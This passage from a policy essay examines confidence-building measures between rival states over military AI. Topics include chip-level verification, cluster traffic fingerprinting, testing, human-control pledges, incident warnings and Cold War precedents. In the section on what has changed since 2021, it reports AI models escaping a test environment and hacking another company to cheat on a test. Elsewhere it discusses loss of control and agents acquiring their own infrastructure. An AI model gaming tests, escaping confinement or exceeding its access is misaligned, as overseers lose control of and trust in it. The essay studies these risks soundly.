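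Rivals would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take seriously the risk that the processor's designer will hide a back door in it. If two blocs could not agree on a design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined 1 in 1,000, and a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance would be much lower if the cheat needed only one altered device, which Aarne and Petrie say may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

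### How close the technology is

Much of this hardware does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how ready they are. On-site inspection and rough monitoring of electricity use are possible now, and software that estimates a chip's location is nearly ready. Some of the tools that a treaty would need most still require research: FlexHEG claims, tamper-resistant counters of a chip's calculations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari found no working prototypes of these. Ansari cites an estimate that such chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers began now, the mechanisms would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034.

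Ansari also argues that the enclosures need not be perfect. A state with advanced laboratories could probably break into a few chips but hardly into thousands, and inspectors mainly need an attack to leave traces. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

Another approach needs no special AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would turn all the traffic into hashes, which are short codes that identify data without revealing it. The inspectors would keep the hashes and the owner would keep the data. Later the inspectors could pick some hashes at random and ask the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. If the owner had misreported 0.1 per cent of its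 records, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this. Optical splitters would let the owner see everything the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, which makes this a more practical first step than redesigning AI chips. But the device is still only a design, and it relies on guards or cameras to make sure there are no other cables. It would also stop only the results of secret work from leaving the building, not the work itself.

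Neither method works on a data centre that inspectors do not know exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that states could track declared chips fairly well, but that finding hidden ones will be the first part of any agreement to fail as dangerous models come to need fewer chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only about 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A government could therefore prove a lot about its declared data centres and still leave its rival worried about undeclared ones.

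The chip tracking now in use or proposed has a narrower purpose, which is to keep American chips out of China. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where the chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, and the US Commerce Department will be able to audit the results. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. These schemes may make Washington more confident about where the chips are, but they give Beijing no information about what American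 data centres are doing.

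## Can they build confidence that AI systems stay reliable and under human control?

A government with peaceful intentions can still field an AI system that acts against its wishes. If the drone crossed the disputed border because of a navigation fault, the neighbouring state may have judged its rival's intentions correctly and still have an armed aircraft in its airspace. To know how much danger it is in, it also needs to know how well the rival controls its machines.

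Governments have always had imperfect control over their forces. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the Battle of New Orleans, which was fought because news of the treaty ending the War of 1812 had not yet arrived. Software makes the problem worse in at least one way, because a fault in one drone is probably in every drone that runs the same version, whereas one disobedient officer does not make a thousand others disobey. Beyond malfunctioning, AI systems might also act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls this "loss of control".

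### How a well-meaning state could lose control

Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that competition could push states into this position even if none of them wanted it. A military that fears falling behind has a reason to shorten its testing. Its rivals then have the same reason, and they may shorten theirs merely because they suspect that others are cutting corners. The result would be a "race to the bottom" on safety. As in the earlier worked example, each side is afraid to show restraint alone, and here restraint means testing thoroughly.

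The pressure is greatest just before and during a war. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Haste is especially risky with machine learning, because a system may do well in the laboratory and then fail when conditions change. There may also be too little data on rare events, such as a nuclear attack, to train a warning system properly.

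Even a well-tested system could cause trouble in a crisis. Soldiers on a contested border can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard an instruction that no longer makes sense, whereas an autonomous system follows its programming. An autonomous patrol boat programmed to chase intruders might chase one on the morning the two governments are due to sign a truce. The boat would be working as designed, but no commander on the spot would have given chase. Since nobody can foresee every situation, a government that sends such systems into a crisis limits its own ability to respond as events change.

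Horowitz and Scharre worry most that leaders could lose control over escalation. Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans about "hyperwar", in which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. If both sides handed decisions to machines to keep up, a routine mistake such as firing on the wrong target could grow into a catastrophe before anyone intervened. Rival algorithms might also trigger reactions in each other that neither side expected, as trading programs have done in financial markets. And leaders who agreed a ceasefire could not recall a system that had lost its radio link.

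The argument about escalation is more speculative than the one about testing because it depends on states delegating a great deal to machines. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre expected military use of AI to be limited and incremental in the near term.

### What has changed since 2021

Some of this reasoning depended on what AI could do at the time. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced systems lacked common sense and could not understand broad guidance. In a CNAS panel discussion that year, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, the researcher Helen Toner said that machine learning was excellent at recommending films but terrible in almost any setting where the outcome really mattered.

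These beliefs are out of date. AI agents now take a broad instruction and work out the steps themselves, and the US military wants to use them in command. In January the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy that includes a project to develop agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

A system that can interpret orders in context is less likely to follow a rule that no longer makes sense, but it can also reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes the incident as the first of its kind to become public. Testers now have to look for unwanted solutions like this one as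 well as the rigid rule-following of the programmed patrol boat. The unwanted solutions are probably harder to find, because testers have to think of them before the system does.

The race that Horowitz and Scharre feared has also become official American policy, though in 2021 they thought talk of an arms race was overblown. In the 2026 strategy, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside contracting and hiring rules. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that a new team could waive any requirement not set in law.

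The Pentagon's independent testing office lost nearly 100 civilian posts in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that, as of February 2026, the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast track for new weapons.

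These figures cover all kinds of weapons, and some rules have become stricter. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that requires programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified and a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. So the United States has not abandoned testing, and nobody has traced an accident to a test that it skipped. But the pressure Horowitz and Scharre predicted is real, and American officials justify it by pointing to rivals, as the two also predicted. Outsiders know much less about China, which publishes no comparable audits of its weapons programmes.

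### The proposed measures and their drawbacks

Horowitz and Scharre offered their measures as ideas to examine rather than as recommendations, and gave a drawback for each.

| Measure | What states would do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of principle or a code of conduct | Set out general rules for using military AI responsibly | Hollow if a state's conduct contradicts them, and a state that holds back is exposed if others cheat |
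| Track II dialogue | Let experts meet who do not speak for their governments | Commits nobody to anything, which limits the benefit |
| Talks between armed forces | Ask and answer questions about planned deployments | Hardest to hold when trust is lowest |
| Public support for testing | Have leaders stress that military AI needs strict testing | Might discourage experiments, and a state may test less than it claims |
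| Openness about test procedures | Publish how they test, without technical details | Could help rivals field more effective weapons |
| Common testing standards | Agree on what good testing involves | Nobody could enforce or verify them, and they could also improve rivals' weapons |
| Shared civilian safety research | Have scientists from rival states work together | The findings could have military uses |
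| Marking autonomous systems | Show the degree of autonomy with paint, lights or radio signals | States could deceive, and observers could misread an honest marking |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of certain zones | Staying out of a disputed area may seem to weaken a claim to it |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Rule out any automatic launch | A state that fears a strike on its leaders gives up a way to guarantee retaliation |
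| No uncrewed nuclear bombers or submarines | Keep people aboard anything that launches nuclear weapons and returns | Some states may want uncrewed craft that can stay hidden or airborne for longer |

Their most developed proposal is an international agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. It would build on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 and on maritime prize law, the old European rules on which ships a captain could attack in wartime and how to treat their crews. Both applied to commanders who were far from their governments and had to act alone, much as an autonomous system does. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and consult afterwards about anything that went wrong, perhaps over a hotline.

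Such an agreement would govern how machines behave, as a rule on drone flights near a border does, so other states could check compliance by radar without seeing the machines' code.

If states could not agree on rules, one of them could announce its own, such as that its autonomous ships would never fire first but would always fire back. If every state did this, none would have a reason to start shooting. But this depends on each ship correctly recognising when it has been fired on. A false alarm could lead one ship to fire, and the other would then fire back.

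Horowitz and Scharre also warn that states will abandon rules that put them at a serious disadvantage. Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. They add that incidents between American and Chinese forces have continued despite earlier agreements on encounters at sea and in the air.

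The drawback that recurs in the table, that safer weapons are also more effective, applies less to some kinds of help than to others. Toner recalled in the CNAS panel that the United States had given the Soviet Union the technology behind permissive action links, which stop anyone without authority from using a nuclear weapon. These locks make unauthorised use less likely without making the missile more accurate. States might therefore find it easier to share methods for recalling or disabling an AI system than methods for testing how well it finds targets.

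### What evidence could show that a system was well tested?

A state that worries about a rival's AI might want assurance that the rival tested the system well, that a human authorises its use, or that the rival would notice a failure and stop it. Any one of these can be true without the others. A thoroughly tested drone may attack without human approval. An officer may approve every strike while relying on software that misidentifies targets. A badly tested drone may do little harm if its operators can call it back at once.

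A state's test results are the most direct evidence that it tests its AI systems well. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) propose in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that states exchange the results of evaluations, which measure how a model performs on set tasks, and of red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it cause harm. These results show how a model behaves but reveal relatively little about how its developers built it.

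Shoker, Reddie and colleagues acknowledge that such tests give only a partial view, since nobody has time to try everything a large model can do. The results may also soon be out of date. The Department of War wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, so the armed forces could replace a model only months after a report on it is exchanged.

Evidence about the testers should last longer. A rival could ask how many there are, whether they can block a weapon, and how often they have done so. Some of the answers for the United States are in the GAO's reports, and they are unflattering. A foreign government that reads the reports gets a more accurate, though probably less favourable, view of American testing.

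States could not rely on each other's word alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that today's AI commitments mostly leave developers to verify their own compliance, and calls for several parties to verify military uses. Chips with a guarantee processor might eventually help. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a military could train its own general-purpose model in a data centre with such chips and then prove which training techniques it had used, including any meant to make the model less risky.

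### Why is a pledge of human control hard to check?

Many states could promise that a human will authorise any use of force, but they might mean different things by it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. American policy requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves "appropriate" open to argument.

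Recent American statements show how much a pledge of human control can leave unspecified. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. In the doctrine, the Pentagon foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and cites adversaries' progress in AI as one reason why fully autonomous systems may become necessary. When Bloomberg asked about this, an official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible, because the doctrine concerns the future while the official was describing the present, and the official did not define which decisions are critical. A foreign government that had heard only the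 official would not know that the Pentagon expects AI to initiate actions.

A person may also be present without having much control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each target is in roughly this position. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. Under it, people must be able to reject the AI's output without disrupting their work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Unclear or very serious cases must go automatically to a more senior level, and the AI's output must never trigger an attack directly.

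To show that it meets this standard, a state could, for example, give an inspector records of how long operators took over each recommendation and how many they rejected. If operators had approved each of the last 5,000 targets within seconds of seeing it, human authorisation would mean very little. But armed forces would be reluctant to show such records to a rival, and could select or alter them first.

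The hardest problem is that the same weapon can often work with or without human approval, and an army could change the setting as soon as an inspector left. A guarantee processor could enforce the approval requirement only while the army left it in the weapon. Aarne and Petrie note that researchers also have yet to work out how to turn commitments to human control into rules that a machine can check. A chip could check that an officer sent a signed code before a launch, but it could not check for "meaningful human control" because it cannot confirm that the officer thought about the decision.

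Nuclear weapons are the easiest case politically, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. But Horowitz told the CNAS panel that it would be "extremely tricky" to verify that no AI plays a part in nuclear decisions. He still thought an unverified declaration worthwhile, because the Biological Weapons Convention has helped create a strong norm without verification. In their report, Horowitz and Scharre add that cheating would do the other parties little harm, since most states would sign only if they already kept humans in control.

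For the same reason, though, the pledge would change little. The states that most need to make it are those tempted by automatic retaliation, and they would be the least likely to sign or comply. The Soviet Union was reportedly tempted in this way when it built its semi-automatic Perimeter system. A ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers would cover much less but should be easier to check, because a crewed bomber needs a cockpit.

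### Would the state notice and stop a failure?

Operators can stop a failing AI system only if they know that it is failing and can still reach it. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, include the abilities to detect unintended consequences and to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the Pentagon applies these principles unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but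 a state cannot promise to notice a system's failures unless it monitors the system.

The ability to stop a system is easier to demonstrate than human authorisation, because observers can see how the machine responds. A state could invite them to an exercise in which it recalled a group of drones in flight, and then cut the radio link to show whether the drones turned back or carried on. The exercise would prove only that recall worked on that day with that software, but it would show that the state had built a way to recall its drones.

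An AI agent loose on computer networks is harder to stop than a drone, which eventually runs out of fuel. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that investigators can at first trace such an agent to the laboratory that built it, but that tracing it becomes harder as the agent acquires its own computing infrastructure. A warning from the state that lost control is therefore most useful in the first hours. However, Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the existing telephone link between the two countries' defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice of a call.

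### How much can a warning tell a rival?

Suppose a government discovers that an AI agent has broken into its power company's network, and investigators trace the agent to a rival state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment, which are easily confused after such an operation. Evidence on one does not settle the others, so although the investigators know whose system acted, the government still needs to know whether the rival ordered the intrusion.

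Either is plausible. Nobody directed the OpenAI models in July 2026, but *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) describes an earlier campaign in which Chinese attackers used Anthropic's Claude model against companies and government agencies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government initially sees a 40 per cent chance that the rival ordered the intrusion. Suppose also that states send a prompt warning in 80 per cent of accidents and, as a cover story, in 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. Out of 100 such intrusions, the government should expect the following.

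| | Prompt warning | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Deliberate attack | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Once states have agreed to warn each other, the absence of a warning is also evidence of whether an attack was deliberate. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls from 0.4 to 0.14 (8 in 56). If none arrives, it rises to 0.73 (32 in 44). A government that would retaliate only if it thought the attack was probably deliberate would hold back in the first case and retaliate in the second.

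The warning is much less useful if attackers learn to imitate it. If they sent a false warning in 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, 24 of the 72 warnings would be false, and a warning would lower the chance of a deliberate attack only from 0.4 to 0.33.

A rival's failure to notice its own accidents does similar damage. Suppose that deliberate attackers again send a warning only 20 per cent of the time, but that states notice just half of their accidents and warn of 80 per cent of those. The government would then receive 24 honest warnings and 8 false ones, so a warning would lower the chance of an attack to 0.25. Silence would be much less informative, since it would follow 36 accidents and 32 attacks, a 0.47 chance of an attack. An agreement to send warnings therefore works best between states that monitor their systems well, and a government that knows its rival monitors poorly should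 be slow to treat silence as evidence of an attack.

States could make false warnings harder to send. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues argue that a claim of malfunction is more credible if the state had already disclosed the flaw that caused it. An attacker could disclose a flaw in advance to prepare an excuse, but its rivals would then know what to defend against. An agreement could also require warnings to include the technical details needed to shut the agent out. Such a warning would be more credible, because a state that had ordered the attack would have to sacrifice the operation to send it.

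The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons, and Lawfare has published a proposal for a similar agreement on AI. The value of such an agreement would depend partly on which incidents it covered. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its proposed criteria on ten incidents and leaves out Israel's reported use of AI to identify targets, because the criteria don't cover military targeting. An agreement with the same limit might cover the intrusion at the power company but not a military drone that picked the wrong target across the border.

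## Which kinds of confidence have earlier measures built?

Proposed confidence-building measures for AI borrow from older agreements on warships, armies, biology and computer networks. Those agreements had fairly clear aims, so it is possible to ask whether states became more confident about what each one addressed. It is harder to tell whether the agreement made them more confident, because states often sign when their relations are already changing.

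### Conduct at sea

In 1967 American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The damage was slight, but Griffiths (2010) recounts in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* that Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, wanted future orders to American captains to include the possible use of weapons. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with this danger and little else. It left both fleets as large as before and free to follow each other around the world.

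The rules required ships to stay clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and refrain from simulating attacks or shining lights at another ship's bridge (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The two navies sent complaints through naval attachés rather than diplomats, and their admirals met every year to review them.

According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the Yom Kippur War in 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

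The yearly figures are rough. The Naval Historical Foundation's review of David Winkler's history *Incidents at Sea* reports that the book lists just over 300 incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have reached that total in under eight years. Either the yearly number kept falling or the two counts use different definitions of an incident.

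The fall also has a rival explanation. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, point out that incidents had already dropped markedly in late 1968 and 1969, before the two sides had agreed to talk. They rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels. The number could evidently change a great deal without an agreement. By 1972 relations were improving, each side's spy ships were as exposed to harassment as the other's, and both governments feared that a collision could lead to war. Redden and Saunders think this fear was probably the most important factor. A Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains were mature enough to handle ships near the Americans.

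The restraint mostly survived when relations soured, which suggests that better relations were not the whole explanation for it. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, an American ship. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the Americans went to Moscow two weeks later. They refused the usual lavish hospitality but discussed the incidents.

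The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and its navy then harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel, and *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes the American fleet commander as saying that the harassment stopped. The US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that year that the Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

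None of this required the Americans to think well of Soviet intentions. At the 1980 review, the Soviet officers kept pointing out that it was not their navy that had invaded Afghanistan. The Americans could believe that and expect a Soviet destroyer to keep its distance, even if they still thought the worst of the Kremlin.

Personal trust between the admirals may have helped. When the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing on the way to the first review in 1973, the American admiral, John Weinel, joked that his side had not finished searching it. His Soviet counterpart took this as the truth and went around Washington praising Weinel's honesty, so his confidence in Weinel was useful even though it was based on a false statement.

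Most of this evidence comes from American officers. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's book, notes that it uses almost no Russian sources, so the Soviet navy's reasons for complying are partly guesswork. One American delegate thought the navy valued the agreement for the prestige of being the only Soviet service with a direct relationship with its American counterpart.

The agreement applied only on the high seas, so it did not cover an incident in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ships asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The admirals discussed it anyway at that summer's review. According to McKinney, the American admiral agreed that such operations were needlessly provocative and recommended backing off. The two governments settled the dispute in 1989.

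The United States and China have had much less success. They signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, but in April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. Redden and Saunders argue that China sometimes broke rules for avoiding collisions on purpose, to make American surveillance near its coast riskier and so discourage it. They call the 1998 agreement vaguer than the Soviet one but do not blame its wording, because other rules already covered how both navies should avoid collisions. Pedrozo adds that between 2005 and 2009 most of the harassment came from Chinese fisheries and oceanographic agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind. Rules of conduct can reassure a state about accidents that both sides want to avoid, but not about risks its rival takes on purpose.

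Later trends are hard to interpret. An article in Lawfare links a rise in incidents between American and Russian forces to worsening political relations, which supports the sceptics. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) also finds that incidents have become more common even though more pairs of states now have such agreements. But more navies are also encountering each other more often, so the risk in each encounter may not have risen. The American and Russian navies were still holding their review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy.

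### Troop movements in Europe

The European agreements aimed to make states surer that an exercise was only an exercise. Their demands grew over time.

| Agreement | Advance notice | Foreign observers | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | 21 days, for manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops | Voluntary | None |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Required from 17,000 troops | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |
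| Vienna Document, 1999 version | 42 days, from 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | As in 1986, plus visits to check the yearly figures |

States could easily follow the Helsinki rules in form only. In 1981 the Soviet Union gave notice of Zapad-81, one of its largest exercises of the Cold War, but did not disclose how many troops would take part. The Stockholm inspections were a real advance. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, which earlier Soviet governments would not have allowed.

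By then, however, Mikhail Gorbachev was in power, and within a few years the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and a separate treaty had required deep cuts in tanks and artillery. These changes did far more than any inspection to remove the fear of a surprise attack. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024), a study of the Cold War measures, concludes that exercises remained a source of conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union, with little sign that participants became confident of each other's good intentions.

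The measures gave governments regular information about each other's armies, but Russia learned to work around them. The Vienna Document exempts exercises that begin without warning to the troops involved, and Russia held many large exercises of this kind. For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the level that would have required them to admit observers. Several NATO governments believed the real number was far higher.

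The Vienna Document could reassure states about a neighbour with nothing to hide, but it could not restrain one that had decided to attack. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activities to ask Russia to explain the forces massing near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not explain, and it invaded less than two weeks later. The refusal gave some warning, but satellites had been showing the build-up for months. Russia has since stopped taking part in the document's yearly exchange of information.

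### Compliance with the ban on biological weapons

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations, hoping to reduce doubts about whether they were obeying the treaty. Each state fills in forms, which nobody checks, on matters such as its high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease.

Participation has been poor, with fewer than half of the members sending in a declaration in most years before 2020. Those that did often interpreted the questions differently, and many declarations circulate only in their original language, which makes it hard to compare countries. The forms also reflect the biology of the 1980s and early 1990s. For example, they cover vaccine factories, but a list of those gives little information about a company that makes DNA to order.

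Many of the states that submit no declaration are small countries with few relevant laboratories and few officials to fill in forms, so a missing declaration doesn't necessarily mean that a state is hiding something. But these gaps also make the system less informative, because when half of the honest states send nothing, a dishonest state can do the same without drawing attention.

The Soviet Union took part in the exchange of declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention from its start in 1987, while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned the programme's extent mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989, not from the declarations. In 1992 Russia used its declaration to admit to a past offensive programme. The declarations could therefore record an admission once a government had decided to make one, but in the most important case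 they failed to show whether a suspected state was complying.

### Being able to reach someone about a cyber incident

Cyber measures have the more modest aim of helping governments reach each other after an intrusion. A government that finds an intruder in its networks may not know who sent it, and needs someone in the other government to ask. The OSCE therefore asks its members to name contact points. The United Nations opened a worldwide directory of contact points in 2024, and more than 100 states have joined it.

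*The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) surveys how six international organisations put such measures into practice, and finds that agreeing on them was easier than carrying them out. Negotiators had looked for wording everyone could accept and left the details for later. Some states also lacked the trained staff to do what they had promised. ECOWAS, the West African group, adopted its measures in 2024 and had not yet begun to implement them.

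Contact points did better because a secretariat can count how many states have named someone and use test messages to check whether those people reply. Progress on vaguer commitments, such as exchanging views on threats, was harder to establish. Pleil also counts "implicit" implementation, where a state does something useful for its own reasons, such as writing a national cyber strategy. Including these actions gives a fuller picture of what states do, but they are weak evidence that the measure changed anything.

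It is also unclear whether the contacts have prevented any conflict. Pleil observes that none of the deceptive cyber operations in the survey, in which attackers posed as someone else or used another group's tools, had led to escalation, so there was no escalation for the contacts to reduce. Nor does being reachable stop a state from attacking. The OSCE adopted its first cyber measures in 2013, with both Russia and Ukraine as members. Two years later hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers, an attack that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

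### Have governments and scholars oversold the idea?

Marie-France Desjardins, the best-known sceptic, wrote before most of these disappointments. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), she argued that enthusiasts had oversold the measures and underrated the obstacles to meaningful agreement. In her view, negotiating them takes as much effort as other ways of managing rivalry and can fail just as easily. States tend to reach agreement after relations have improved, so the agreement should not get credit for the improvement. She also warned that states that have signed may apply the measures selectively or use them to deceive.

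Desjardins also complained, in a passage quoted in a Stimson Center handbook (1998), that specialists were relabelling all sorts of dealings between states as confidence-building measures. The emphasis had moved from military security to cooperation in general. Her complaint is still fair, because a state can fulfil some cyber measures with a strategy it would have written anyway.

The dates partly support Desjardins on timing. Moscow took more than two years to accept Washington's offer of naval talks, and the two sides signed the 1972 agreement at a summit meant to celebrate better relations. The Stockholm conference, whose history Lundin recounts in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, opened in January 1984, when tensions were very high, and reached agreement in September 1986, after the Soviet leadership had changed. But fear can evidently substitute in part for better relations.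 The hotline of 1963 followed a crisis that nearly ended in nuclear war, and fear of escalation also helped produce the 1972 agreement.

In defense of the measures, another chapter of the Stimson Center handbook argues that they helped prevent hostilities from breaking out in South Asia and the Middle East even without political reconciliation. That argument became harder to sustain for South Asia the year after the chapter appeared, when India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Puscas makes the narrower point that the measures' voluntary character has sometimes encouraged states to join and comply.

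The Canadian scholar James Macintosh, whose views Griffiths summarises, thinks critics and diplomats pay too much attention to the measures themselves. He thinks the process matters more, in which officials set out to change a hostile relationship and may succeed without any formal document. This reply is hard to test, because if meetings count as progress whatever happens afterwards, no outcome could show that they had failed.

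The naval reviews are better evidence in defence of confidence-building measures, because the participants could point to changes in behaviour. In his dissertation, *Cold War at Sea*, Winkler concludes that these navy-to-navy channels changed the two fleets' behaviour more successfully than ordinary diplomacy had. Desjardins may therefore be right about how agreements begin but wrong that they achieve little. Better relations helped bring about the 1972 agreement, but it was still working in 1983, when relations were very poor.

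### Where AI breaks the analogy

The older measures worked best when they covered conduct both sides could see, or something as simple as whether an official answers a message. They gave states useful knowledge of routine troop movements for as long as the governments cooperated. They did not establish that a rival was peaceful, and unverified declarations did not reveal a hidden weapons programme.

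The closest match for the naval rules would be rules for drones and uncrewed ships that meet in the open, but the analogy is imperfect. The 1972 agreement required captains to follow international collision rules that were then close to adoption and built on more than a century of shared practice. Griffiths stresses that sailors of all nations have a common professional culture. The engineers who build autonomous weapons for rival states have no such shared rules, and many of them work for private companies that would not take part in the negotiations.

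Corrections would also work differently. The Soviet navy could order its captains to stop a practice. An army could fix a fault by changing the software in every drone at once, which might be faster and more thorough than retraining officers. But the next update could bring the fault back, and a yearly review would be too slow for armed forces that hope to adopt new models within weeks of their release.

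AI agents on computer networks resemble the naval case even less. After a collision at sea, both captains know that it happened and whose ships were involved, so their navies can argue about who was at fault. A government may not discover an agent in its systems for months, and the state it came from may honestly deny knowing about it, so the two governments might first have to establish whether there was an incident at all. A contact directory would help them start that conversation, though the person who answers might have to ask a company what happened.

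Declarations about AI models would probably resemble the biological forms more than the naval rules, and would go out of date even faster. Unless other states could check the declarations, a state running a secret programme could submit one every year without revealing it, as the Soviet Union did.

States also lack a public count of dangerous encounters between rival states' AI systems to use as a baseline. The navies were recording incidents before they signed their agreement, so the fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 can be estimated, though it is open to dispute. Governments that want to know in ten years whether an AI agreement has worked would need to agree soon on what counts as an incident and start keeping records.

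## How can states with rival goals have interests in common?

The American and Soviet navies mostly kept to their 1972 agreement while they prepared to fight each other. Both wanted to win a war if one came, but neither wanted a collision to start one.

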